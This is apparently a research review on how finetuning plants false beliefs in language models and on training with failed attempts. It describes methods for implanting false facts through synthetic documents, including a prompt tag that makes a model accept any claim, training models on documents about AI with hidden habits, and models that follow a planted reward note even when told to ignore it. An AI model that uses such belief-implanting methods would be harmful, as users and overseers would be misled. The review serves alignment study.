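Finetuning a new model for every false belief is slow, so in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any claim placed in a certain tag in its prompt. Their documents resemble those of Slocum and colleagues but cover up to 10,000 false claims. They put the claim, inside the tag, before each document and excluded the tag from the training loss. To test the model, they filled the tag with claims it had not trained on.

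The main model was Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Sutradhar and Roger measured how often it used a new claim as its own knowledge, without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the share was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The model has learned to treat whatever is in the tag as true. It has not internalised the new claim, which is in its context. Nothing in the tag indicates that the claim is true, but in training, the document that followed always agreed with it. The researchers also mixed in some documents about true claims so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood.

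The habit was shallower than the one produced by ordinary finetuning on a single claim. In one test, the user objected twice and cited authoritative sources, and the model still held to the claim in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with under 1 per cent for the original model. Models finetuned on the one claim held to it more often than either. With the larger Qwen3.6 27B, the share of answers that acted on the claim reached about 0.9, but the share that did so without citing the prompt was never above 0.2. The larger model was mostly following the tag openly, which is not much evidence that it believed the claim.

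They also used a *Jacobian lens*, a method that translates activations partway through a model into the words they point towards. At the end of the tag, they counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The original model averaged 0.53 such words for false claims and 0.01 for true ones. After training, the average for false claims fell to 0.01. The count also fell for false statements put in the prompt without a tag, from 1.74 to about 0.3. Training on false documents seems to have weakened the model's reaction to falsehoods in its prompt generally, although the effect was strongest inside the tag. This word count can miss disbelief that takes some other form.

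When the model trained on the tagged documents alone, false claims appeared in its answers at a rate of 0.56 even with no tag in the prompt. So Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant claim, all answered by the original model. At the learning rate they chose, belief in the false claims stayed at its original level when the tag was absent, but higher rates raised it. Marking every document may therefore not be enough to confine what the model learns to prompts with the mark. The model may also need examples of how to answer when the mark is absent.

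### Damage to the sense of what is real

Finetuning on invented documents can change more than the belief it targets. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 48 things was real or fictional, and recorded the probability of the answer "real". Half were real, such as the Irrawaddy River, and half were made-up counterparts, such as the "Ondari River". They scored each model by subtracting the average probability for the made-up things from the average for the real ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

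The original model scored 0.94. Models finetuned on a single false claim averaged 0.62, and the model trained with the tag scored 0.84. With only 24 pairs, the uncertainty intervals for the original and tag-trained models overlap. The single-claim models remained just as confident about real things, but they gave made-up things a 34 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. They did much better on famous fiction such as Hogwarts, where the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.93.

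Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this *reality drift* and found that it extended to famous fiction. They trained Qwen3 14B on documents describing AI systems with hidden habits, such as promoting animal welfare at every opportunity. Afterwards the model rated the Tyrell Corporation, the android maker in *Blade Runner*, 53 per cent likely to be real, up from 3 per cent.

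This complicates the disclaimer results, because a model that has become readier to treat anything it reads about as real might accept a claim partly for that reason, even with a warning. It is uncertain how much this affected Slocum and colleagues' models. Their standard recipe included a neutral tag, and Nutter and colleagues found that such a tag cut the average probability given to made-up things from 59 to 28 per cent, but also weakened the trained habit.

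### From finetuning to pretraining

Nutter and colleagues also tested whether reality drift comes from the documents or from the stage at which the model trains on them. They mixed the animal-welfare documents with general web text, trained the model on the mixture before any chat training, and then trained it to follow instructions. The usual method, finetuning a finished chat model, is less like what happens when false material is part of the original training data.

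The early-trained model assigned a probability of around 95 per cent to the existence of the invented organisations and products in the documents, about the same as a model finetuned at the end. A comparison model that had not seen the documents assigned 53 per cent. But the probability for unrelated made-up things rose by only 5 points, so most of the drift seems to be a side effect of finetuning a finished model. The trained habit was also weaker in the early-trained model, which scored 46, compared with 66 for the late-trained model and 29 for the comparison model. This was one habit in one model, and the training that followed the documents was far lighter than a company would use. Still, the results suggest that finetuning gives a fair idea of whether a model will take in the content, but may exaggerate how much the content affects its behaviour.

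Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations on the first few words of unrelated web pages before and after finetuning. The difference alone often revealed the topic of the finetuning. For the cake model, for instance, it corresponded to culinary words. Minder and colleagues think this is overfitting, because a model trained only on documents about cakes can lower its loss by representing cakes whatever the input. Mixing in ordinary web text reduced the traces sharply, although in one small Llama model it also weakened the false belief. Broad chat training left few traces or none.

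The finetuning results probably overstate, in some respects, how easily a verdict gets lost in pretraining. In the disclaimer experiments, the warning came with a single topic and the documents never disagreed with each other. A debunked rumour in pretraining makes up a tiny part of the data, and other pages on the same subject may contradict it. The model also sees words like "false" and "retracted" applied to many different claims, which gives it a chance to learn what they imply.

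In other respects, these experiments may understate the effect, because every document opened with an explicit warning, which many refutations on the web lack. The model had also already learned to interpret warnings.

The documents were also unlike real refutations. Below the warning, each one presented the claim as true, with invented experts and supporting evidence. A competent fact-check might state the rumour once and then use the rest of the page to explain why it is wrong and what happened. That gives the model many tokens of correct content to learn, in addition to a label. The documents Slocum and colleagues tested are closer to a forged article with a notice at the top, or to a retracted paper whose full text is still online.

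## Experiments in which a tag predicts whether a text is reliable

In the disclaimer experiments, every document had a warning, but nothing else in the training data depended on whether the warning was right. In the experiment with random strings by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, a mark predicted whether a statement would agree with other texts. They call the result *implicit meta-learning*. During ordinary training, a model learns which marks identify useful text, and then learns more from text with those marks. This is meta-learning because the model learns how to learn, and it is implicit because nobody designed the training procedure to produce it.

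### The two-stage experiment

The researchers used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and 4,000 famous people. They wrote six questions about each person, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced every name with a random alias such as "xyz", so the model had to infer whom the alias stood for before it could use what it had learned about the person.

Short texts called definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", gave the model a hint about who an alias referred to. Each consisted of a tag, an alias and a name. The tags were random strings of six characters, so they meant nothing to the model at first. One tag always came before definitions that agreed with the question-answer pairs. If such a definition linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The other tag always came before definitions that disagreed with the pairs.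 For instance, a definition might link abc to Socrates although abc lived in the United Kingdom according to the pairs. Definitions and questions were separate texts, so a definition could help the model answer a question only if the model had stored it in its weights.

In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, but saw no questions about them. The researchers then asked about these aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times with fresh aliases and tags. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

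The model must have partly internalised the misleading definitions, despite their unreliable tag and the five training questions about each alias that contradicted them. It did slightly worse on aliases with an unreliable definition than on aliases that had question-answer pairs but no definition in the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the model probably learned the misleading definitions because the alias and the wrong name were next to each other.

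The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name, the model did better on these than on definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers say they are unsure why. Learning to discount the unreliable tag without learning to trust the reliable one would not explain the difference, because the model should then have done about equally well on both. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

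### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The effect depended on how well the tag predicted whether a definition agreed with the question-answer pairs. When each tag came before equal numbers of agreeing and disagreeing definitions, the model treated the two tags alike and internalised definitions according to whether they fitted the questions. As the tags became more reliable, the model treated them more differently. At 95 per cent reliability, it internalised wrong definitions with the good tag more than correct definitions with the bad tag, so the tag counted for more than the evidence in the question-answer pairs. A model that learns to trust a source may therefore absorb that source's occasional errors more readily than true statements from an unreliable source.

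The effect was clear only when the name came last, as in "tag, alias, name" or "alias, tag, name". When the alias came after the name, the model could barely answer questions about the alias. This fits the *reversal curse*, a known weakness in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

The most relevant order for refutations is "alias, name, tag", in which the tag follows the content. With this order, the tag made no difference to answers to direct questions about the name and had only a weak effect on answers to questions about gender, birth and so on. This fits the earlier argument about verdicts that follow their content, although a real rebuttal, unlike a random tag, usually also contains new information about the subject.

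The effect was stronger in larger Pythia models and first became noticeable at one billion weights. The smaller models may not have learned enough about the people to detect that a definition and an answer disagreed. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 7B, the larger GPT-Neo models and an image classifier, and with a data set about films and books. The results for T5-3B, a model with a different architecture, were much less clear.

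They also trained a tiny model from scratch on a number puzzle. Each alias stood for a number, and the questions asked whether that number appeared in a list of eight. With 12 practice questions per alias, the effect was weak but present. With more, the model's accuracy could reach 99 per cent, and the definitions no longer affected its performance in either stage. It apparently learned to use the definitions and their tags only when the practice questions weren't enough.

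### Two news sources that disagree

In the same year, Berglund and colleagues ran a similar experiment with named sources. They finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training set also contained descriptions with no source, and these agreed with one outlet or the other. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did, having trained it on only the two conflicting descriptions of each.

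| Share of unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When TechNews was right three times in four, the model gave TechNews's version more than nine times in ten. It mostly followed the more reliable outlet instead of dividing its answers in proportion to the outlets' records. The figures are averages over five training runs, and the 60 per cent in the last row is probably noise or a slight initial bias toward TechNews.

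The test only required the model to recall a description. Early experiments in which it also had to behave like the chatbot were inconclusive. The gap between the outlets looks far larger than that between Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags, but the two can't be compared directly because the tasks are too different. GPT-3 had to choose between two rival accounts, whereas Pythia had only one definition per alias and either used it or didn't.

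*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) interprets the results of both experiments as inference to the best explanation, in which the model concludes that one source is reliable because it agrees with the other texts. The paper's own tests suggest that models don't make such inferences consistently. After training on descriptions of three invented chatbots, GPT-4o could identify one of them, Pangolin, from sample replies in German but struggled to name the other two from theirs.

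### How a tag could change what a model learns

Since the training losses were almost the same for both tags, the tag must have affected how much the model's learning carried over from the definitions to the questions. Training on a definition d moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on d. To a first approximation, the loss on a question-answer pair q then changes by

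ΔL(q) ≈ −η ∇L(d) · ∇L(q)

where η is the size of the step and ∇L, the *gradient*, is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and training on the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition perfectly and answer no better than before.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' first explanation is *gradient alignment*. They propose that the first stage makes the gradients of definitions and questions point in more similar directions when the definition has the reliable tag. They checked this on definitions and questions that the model hadn't yet trained on, and the angle between the gradients was smaller for the reliable tag.

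One proposed explanation for the tags' effect is that training usually uses small random batches of data. Earlier theoretical work found that this favours states in which the gradients of different batches agree, a preference that should weaken as the batches get larger. The effect did shrink with larger batches, and it nearly disappeared when one batch held almost all the data. But the model also got worse at everything else, so this is weak evidence.

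According to the formula, an update on a definition improves an answer because the gradients overlap, so I think measuring more overlap for the reliable tag comes closer to restating the result than explaining it. It remains unclear why the first stage makes the overlap depend on the tag, even for aliases the model has never seen.

The second explanation, *selective retrieval*, is that the model may store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways and learn to look up only the reliable ones when answering. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which tag an alias's definition had carried, using the model's activations while it answered questions. The classifier did no better than guessing with the usual word order, but it succeeded with the order "alias, tag, name".

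A failed classifier doesn't prove that the information is missing. But if the model can't recover the tag, then the verdict affected how strongly it learned the content and was later lost. In the sleeper effect, by contrast, people remember a message but stop discounting it once its source no longer comes to mind. A model that discounts a text while learning it would not need to retain the source.

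A model can retain some information about when it was trained on something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned a small Llama model on six sets of aliases, one after another. A classifier could tell aliases in the first set from aliases in the last with about 90 per cent accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With some extra training, the model itself could report which stage an alias came from with about 80 per cent accuracy, even for aliases left out of that extra training.

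The contrast with human memory needs qualifying, because a model's weights can hold a rough trace of when the model last trained on a subject, even if they keep no record of each reading. This trace doesn't include who made a claim or whether anyone rejected it. It also gets stronger with more training on the same material, so it doesn't depend on time alone.

### An example with two weights

A model with only two weights, w and v, shows why a warning might fail on its own but work when other texts make it useful for prediction. The *log-odds* of a claim with probability p, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), are w without a warning and w + v with one. A transformer has no single weight for a claim or a warning, so this model is only an illustration.

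Now train this model on documents that open with a warning and then make the claim. The loss on such a document depends only on the sum w + v, so each training step raises both weights by the same amount. Training continues until the probability of the claim after a warning is 0.9, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.2. If w₀ and v₀ are the starting values, the final value of w is

w = (w₀ − v₀ + 2.2) / 2

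If the warning makes no difference at first, v₀ is 0. A fairly plausible claim might start at w₀ = −1, a probability of 0.27 without a warning. Training raises w to 0.6 and this probability to 0.65, so the model now treats the claim as more likely true than false, although every document labelled it false. For a far-fetched claim that starts at w₀ = −4, the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.29. This is a larger rise in log-odds, but the model still treats the claim as probably false. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers helped with absurd claims but hardly with plausible ones.

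Suppose the training data also includes texts that keep the probability of the claim at 0.1 without a warning. Then w must be −2.2, and v must be 4.4 for the probability to reach 0.9 after a warning. The model now makes the claim after a warning and rejects it otherwise.

| Starting point | Without a warning, before | Without a warning, after |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claim, warning has no effect yet (w₀ = −1, v₀ = 0) | 0.27 | 0.65 |
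| Far-fetched claim, warning has no effect yet (w₀ = −4, v₀ = 0) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Plausible claim, other texts hold it down without a warning | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Plausible claim, opening words already make it likely (w₀ = −1, v₀ = 3) | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Plausible claim, opening words make it less likely (w₀ = −1, v₀ = −2) | 0.27 | 0.83 |

In the last two rows, the opening words already mean something to the model. The second-to-last row uses an instruction to pretend, and training hardly changes w. The last row uses a warning that leads the model to expect a rejection, and training raises w a lot. Slocum and colleagues' more emphatic warnings didn't backfire in this way, so the last row shouldn't be taken as a prediction, but it does suggest that understanding the word "false" wouldn't by itself protect a model.

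### Why tags worked where disclaimers did little

The most likely reason, I think, is that the tag experiments contained the equivalent of those other texts. I infer this from comparing the studies, none of which tested it. In the first stage, the question-answer pairs had no tags, and the model did worse on them if it believed definitions with the bad tag. Berglund and colleagues' unsourced descriptions served the same purpose for the two news outlets. In the disclaimer experiments, nothing in the training data penalised the model for believing the claim.

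However, the two-weight example covers only the first stage. In the second stage, no other texts counteracted the new definitions, so the model must have carried over what it had learned from other aliases. The explanation suggested for the pretending instruction, that the model had less to learn, doesn't apply here because the tags did not make the definitions any easier to predict. Gradient alignment is therefore still worth pursuing, even if it is incomplete.

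Other experiments also suggest that models learn to use a signal when it helps them predict something else. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small transformers on pairs of facts. In a share ρ of the pairs, both facts were correct, and in the rest both had random answers. A model that recognises the first fact as wrong can be less confident about the second. If there are many possible answers, knowing which kind of pair it is saves

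H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits of loss on the second answer. This comes to a full bit when half the pairs are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. Even at 99 per cent, the model learned to represent true and false statements differently, though only some time after it had memorised the facts. A model that trains only briefly on warned documents might similarly learn their content before it learns to make use of the warning.

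Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real text. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked about 2 per cent of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. So keeping track of what is false would help a model predict ordinary text, but only slightly.

In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) show that a model can come to rely strongly on a mark that always predicts the answer. They finetuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always stood beside the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97 to 100 per cent of the time. The meaningless word "Florp" worked just as well as "Reward". On a set of science questions, a Qwen model followed the misplaced note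 95 per cent of the time if the note had always marked the correct option in training, but only 5 per cent if it had done so half the time.

This ability differs from implicit meta-learning because the mark was in the prompt when the models answered. But as in the tag experiments, a mark's record in training mattered more than what the word meant. A separate test also suggests this, since two of the models still followed the note in at least 97 per cent of cases when Jia and Wu told them to ignore it.

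The studies differ in other ways that could also explain the results. A definition is a few tokens long, so the tag is always close to the name. The disclaimer experiments used much longer documents, and far more of them for each claim, and each document stated the claim repeatedly. Once a document had mentioned the claim, the model could predict later mentions from the text just before them, without needing the warning at the top.

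The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem. The tags had a small effect, and the model partly internalised even the unreliable definitions. A difference that shows up across 20 runs on thousands of aliases would be easy to miss in a test of 24 claims. To separate these explanations, researchers could put the same warning on documents about many false claims, add ordinary texts that state the truth about half of them, and test whether the model is then less likely to treat the other half as true.

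### From random tags to real sources

Pretraining resembles the tag experiments in one respect, since many web pages agree with a correct debunking and contradict the claim. Models do learn the reputations of real sources in this way. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) examines models that process both images and text, and finds internal features that respond to the names of the *New York Times*, Reuters and the BBC, and others that respond to tabloids. When the researchers varied the outlet and the quality of the sourcing, the outlet influenced the models' credibility judgements about 1.8 times as much as the sourcing did. The models rated a poorly sourced story from a respected outlet as credible, and a well-sourced story from a disreputable one as not credible. But when asked only about the sourcing, they judged it well and almost ignored the outlet.

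Similarly, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that when texts in the prompt contradict each other, models tend to give the answer supported by the source with the better reputation. Asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to learn how it uses them, because its answers often differ from what it does in practice.

Stating that a source is bad appears to work less well. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt for a four-option question included a predictor's answer and the predictor's accuracy. Both models tested on this moved towards the predictor's answer even when the stated accuracy was 0 per cent, which implies that the answer is wrong.

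These three studies measure how models judge sources named in the prompt. Implicit meta-learning would predict that a model learned less from the tabloids during training, but the studies don't show this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their reliance on toy data sets as one of the main limits of their work.

Pretraining data also rarely has anything as clear as a tag. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models usually train on documents without any record of their source, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Style may be enough to distinguish a tabloid from an encyclopedia, but it helps much less with a retracted paper, which has the same style as a sound one and, if the copy predates the retraction, no retraction notice.

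## Training on failed attempts and wrong solutions

A refuted claim is usually a sentence or two long and contains little to learn besides the claim itself. A failed attempt is longer, and parts of it may be correct. A student's broken proof may contain a page of good algebra before the mistake, and a patch that fails its tests may still change the right function. Developers therefore have a reason to train on failed attempts that doesn't apply to refuted claims.

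Much of the research concerns *agents*, models that act step by step, for instance by clicking through a web shop or running commands on a computer. The record of one run is called a *trajectory*. According to *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026), standard training methods discard 60 to 75 per cent of collected trajectories because the agent failed.

### One failed purchase

*Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a shopping task in which a user asks for a beige bath brush with a long handle for under $40. The agent searches the shop, opens a suitable product and then clicks on green instead of beige. If the agent then bought the green brush, a developer could train on this run in four ways.

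| Treatment | What the model trains on | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | The request, the search, the click on green, the purchase | How to search, and also to answer a request for beige with green |
| Marked as failed | The same run after the words "the following attempt failed" | The same, though it may tie the click on green to the label |
| Corrected | The click on green, a remark that the user wanted beige, a click on beige, the purchase | How to notice and repair a wrong choice, but also to make one |
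| Masked | The failed run, with the click on green and the purchase excluded from the training loss | How to search, and nothing about colours |

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the training set contains ten requests like this one and the agent wrongly clicked on green in three of them. A model that fits the unmarked runs perfectly gives green a probability of 0.3, since that minimises the loss. It then gets the colour wrong three times in ten if it samples actions according to their probabilities, but never if it always takes the most probable action. Unmarked errors can therefore be fairly harmless as long as correct steps outnumber them at the same point.

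A correction leaves the probability of clicking on green at 0.3, but the model also learns what to do next, so it still ends up buying the beige brush. Masking changes the loss itself:

L = −Σ mᵢ log p(sᵢ | u, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here u is the request, sᵢ is the i-th step, and mᵢ is 0 for a wrong step and 1 for any other. With the three wrong clicks masked, only the seven clicks on beige count, and the best-fitting probability of green falls to zero. The wrong clicks stay in the context for later steps, so a developer can mask an error and still train on its correction.

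### Marking the attempt as failed

Ding compared marked and unmarked failures directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted tasks in WebArena, a collection of realistic websites, and in ToolBench, which tests the use of online services. Ding then finetuned newer models on GPT-3.5 Turbo's runs and tested them on other tasks. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5 7B, in per cent.

| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
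|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.2 | 44.6 |
| Failures, unmarked | 13.9 | 54.8 |
| Failures, marked as failed | 14.5 | 55.6 |
| Successes only | 17.8 | 61.2 |
| Successes and relabelled failures | 26.5 | 72.6 |

Even unmarked failures were much better than no training, so the model must have learned something useful from them. But it learned more from 500 successful WebArena runs than from 3,000 failed ones. Adding the words "the following attempt failed" raised scores for all four models on both tests, but only by 0.4 to 0.8 points. The disclaimers on plausible false claims had a similarly small effect. The reason may be the same, since the training set apparently contained no unlabelled successes to counteract the failures.

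Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) label both failed and successful runs in *Learning From Failure*. Failed examples get the instruction "Please generate a solution that incorrectly answers the question", and successful ones get the same sentence with "correctly", as quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine-tuning with negative samples, possible?* A developer can then use the "correctly" version for real tasks.

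This differs from Ding's label in two ways that earlier experiments suggest matter. The label now predicts what follows, as the tags did in implicit meta-learning. It is also an instruction to fail, much like the instruction to pretend that kept models from believing false claims.

These advantages are theoretical, and the one comparison available here is unfavourable. Chen and colleagues list an average score of 0.567 for this method on three agent tasks with Llama 3 8B, against 0.657 for ordinary finetuning on successful runs. However, they were promoting a rival method, and differences in the training data could explain the gap.

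### Correcting the error at once

In part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model benefits from seeing mistakes followed immediately by corrections. They trained models from scratch on machine-generated school maths problems, which let them control every error. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and the solution works out one quantity per sentence. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so almost all the difficulty is in finding an order in which the quantities can be worked out.

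The typical mistake on such problems is to start on a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on. The researchers inserted such mistakes at random. A sentence would begin to define the wrong quantity, a special token meaning "go back" would follow, and then the solution would continue correctly. They compared this data with error-free data of the same total length, so the models trained on errors saw fewer problems.

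The models did better the more errors the data contained, up to the highest rate tested, a 50 per cent chance of a mistake before each step. On one set of problems that needed 23 operations, compared with at most 15 in training, accuracy rose from 78 to 94 per cent. Masking the mistakes barely changed accuracy. At the 50 per cent rate, the average across all tests was 97.5 per cent without masking and 97.7 per cent with it.

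The models rarely made such mistakes, even though the verdict comes after the content and the loss therefore rewards predicting them. With a 20 per cent error rate in training, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

Ye and colleagues attribute this to the errors being scattered. Suppose two correct steps and eight wrong ones are possible at some point, and half of the training solutions go wrong there. Each correct step then has probability 0.25 and each wrong one only about 0.06, so a model that picks the likeliest step still picks a correct one. A debunked rumour is different, because everyone who debunks it quotes the same claim. The errors were also very mild. Each wrong step named a quantity too early and stopped there, so the models never trained on a wrong number.

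False verdicts, however, could do harm. The researchers also tried an easier method in which they copied the start of a later step to an earlier place and marked it as a mistake, even though some of these steps were possible at that point. At a 10 per cent rate, average accuracy was 95.5 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent for error-free data. At a 50 per cent rate, it fell to 74.6 per cent.

Recognising a mistake was much easier than correcting it. Even in models trained on error-free solutions, a simple classifier could predict from the activations, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether a step was possible yet. But when the researchers used this signal to make a model go back and try again, accuracy on the hard problems rose only from 78 to 80 per cent, because the second attempt was drawn at random from the same probabilities as the first.

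Leaving a mistake in the prompt can make a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six small models were to repeat a tool call that had just failed. When the prompt included the failed call and its error message, the probability of repeating the call, among a fixed set of options, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect. The experiment tested the models' responses to prompts without training them on the failures, but it suggests why a model might need practice at trying something different after an error.

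Ye and colleagues then asked whether finetuning on corrected errors could replace pretraining on them. They took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and finetuned it with LoRA, which saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones. LoRA finetuning mostly failed. The smallest setting lowered average accuracy from 91.8 to 85.2 per cent, and the best raised it to only 92.9, compared with 96.2 for pretraining on the same kind of data. Finetuning all the weights worked, reaching 96.9 per cent, but required as much training as the original pretraining.

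Masking also mattered more here, raising the score at the smallest setting from 85.2 to 90.5, still below the original model's. A small update may be enough for a model to learn the errors but not the corrections, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

They recommended adding corrected errors to pretraining data because people usually delete their mistakes before publishing, which makes such text rare on the web. It is less rare now that reasoning models write a great deal of it. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" were prominent in the long solutions of one small Qwen model.

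### Masking the wrong steps

Real agents' mistakes are less random than the ones Ye and colleagues inserted. In *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training models to fix software bugs, the agent that produced the training runs kept making the same kinds of faulty request, such as asking to see lines 345 to 381 of a file with only 380 lines. An error that recurs in the same form is more likely to become the trained model's most probable action, which is a good reason to mask it.

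Tao and colleagues searched the runs for error messages and left the actions that caused them out of the loss. This raised the share of bugs fixed from 40.2 to 42.2 per cent for an 8-billion-weight model and from 50.4 to 52.6 per cent for a 32-billion-weight one. The test, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 bugs, so each gain is about ten more bugs fixed. A gain that small could be luck in one comparison, but leaving out these actions also helped both models, by 2.4 and 3.0 points, without the researchers' other refinement, training on easier tasks first.

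However, an error message does not always mean that the agent made a mistake. Programmers usually start fixing a bug by triggering it, so a failing test at that stage is expected. Tao and colleagues therefore did not mask errors that came from reproducing bugs or running tests. They also kept about 4,000 runs in which the agent found the right file but failed to repair it. Adding these runs raised the smaller model's score from 41.0 to 42.2 per cent, so the model could learn where to look for a bug even from unsuccessful runs.

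Chen and colleagues combined masking with corrections. A large model monitored a small Llama 2 agent and intervened when it judged an action to be wrong. In the bath brush example, it wrote, in the agent's voice, that green did not match the request, and then clicked on beige. The researchers collected 708 such runs, all successful, and trained a new agent on them and half of their ordinary successful runs. They masked the wrong actions but not the corrections.

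The corrections raised the average score from 0.624 to 0.672, whereas adding the other half of the ordinary runs instead, a much larger set, raised it only to 0.636. Without masking, the corrections gave an average of 0.665. With fewer than 220 tasks in each test, that difference of 0.007 is no evidence that masking helped. The agent did much better without the mask on one test of household tasks (0.816 against 0.716) and much worse on one test of science experiments (0.576 against 0.660). Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong actions do less harm in the household tasks.

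Masking seems most worthwhile when finetuning is brief and the errors recur. It also requires finding the errors, which is easy when a computer prints an error message but much harder in ordinary prose. Filtering single tokens out of pretraining data has the same problem.

### Finding a request that the attempt fulfilled

The green brush would have been the right purchase for someone who asked for a green one. Ding's main method keeps the agent's actions and rewrites the request to match them, so that a failed run becomes a successful run at a different task. The idea comes from *hindsight experience replay*, a 2017 technique from robotics and game-playing research.

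In Ding's version, one model lists what the agent actually achieved and writes a request that those achievements satisfy. A second model from another developer must agree. The method discards runs with serious reasoning errors. Human annotators judged 97 per cent of the accepted WebArena pairs to be valid.

The gains in the table are large, with WebArena success rising from 17.8 to 26.5 per cent, but rewriting the requests does not account for all of them. Ding also used *preference training*, which trains the model to favour one example in a pair over the other. The preferred example was a run with its new request, and the rejected example was the same run with its original request. Without preference training, the score was 24.0. When Ding assigned the new requests at random, the score was 20.4, which was higher than the score for successes alone. Part of the benefit apparently came from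 extra practice at the form of the task, whatever the request was.

Preference training builds the verdict into the loss, which pushes the model away from the rejected example in a way that a label does not. This may be why negative examples are sometimes very informative. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that in one phase of training, an additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one.

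Rewriting the request helped most when the agent had left a task incomplete (11.0 points on WebArena) or broken one of the user's conditions (9.6). It helped least when a tool had crashed (2.0), presumably because such a run achieves nothing that a new request could ask for.

A refuted claim could get similar treatment. The statement that *Acinonyx kurteni* was the earliest cheetah is wrong, but it correctly answers a question about what a retracted paper claimed. Ding's results don't show that this would work for facts, since a model might still learn to associate the fossil with the claim.

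### Wrong answers from sound working

Several studies of mathematical reasoning seem to show that this care is unnecessary. They use *reasoning traces*, the working a model writes out before its answer. Developers often train small models on traces from larger ones and normally keep only those with correct final answers, but the rejected traces are often nearly as good for training.

Yu and colleagues had a small Qwen model attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 traces with correct answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They finetuned several models on either the correct or the wrong traces, with no labels, corrections or masks. On maths tests, the models trained on wrong answers reached 97.7 per cent of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and 94.7 per cent of their improvement over the original models.

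The models even got better at the problems whose wrong solutions they had trained on. Qwen3 4B originally solved 13.1 per cent of its training problems. It solved 34.6 per cent after training on wrong solutions and 36.4 per cent after training on correct ones.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models mainly learn how to reason from such traces, for instance how to break a problem into parts and keep going, and that they rely on facts they already know. In support, they report that an 8-billion-parameter model improved about as much when trained on 444 problems it could already solve almost every time as when trained on 3,000 randomly chosen problems.

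In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found that small models could learn more from a larger model's wrong traces than from correct solutions written by people. On school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39 per cent after training on human solutions, 58 per cent after training on correct traces and 59 per cent after training on wrong ones. The researchers think that models learn more easily from text written by a similar model. The human solutions also became better training data when the larger model paraphrased them without changing the content.

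They also checked whether the final answer reflected the quality of the reasoning. Of ten traces with wrong answers from one model, six had only minor faults. Of ten traces with the correct answer, four were fundamentally flawed. One problem asked for the number of ways to choose four courses out of six, including English and at least one of two maths courses. The model confused the cases and counted some combinations twice, yet its total, 3 + 3 + 3 = 9, was correct. A filter that checks only final answers would keep this trace and discard an otherwise sound one with a slip in the last line.

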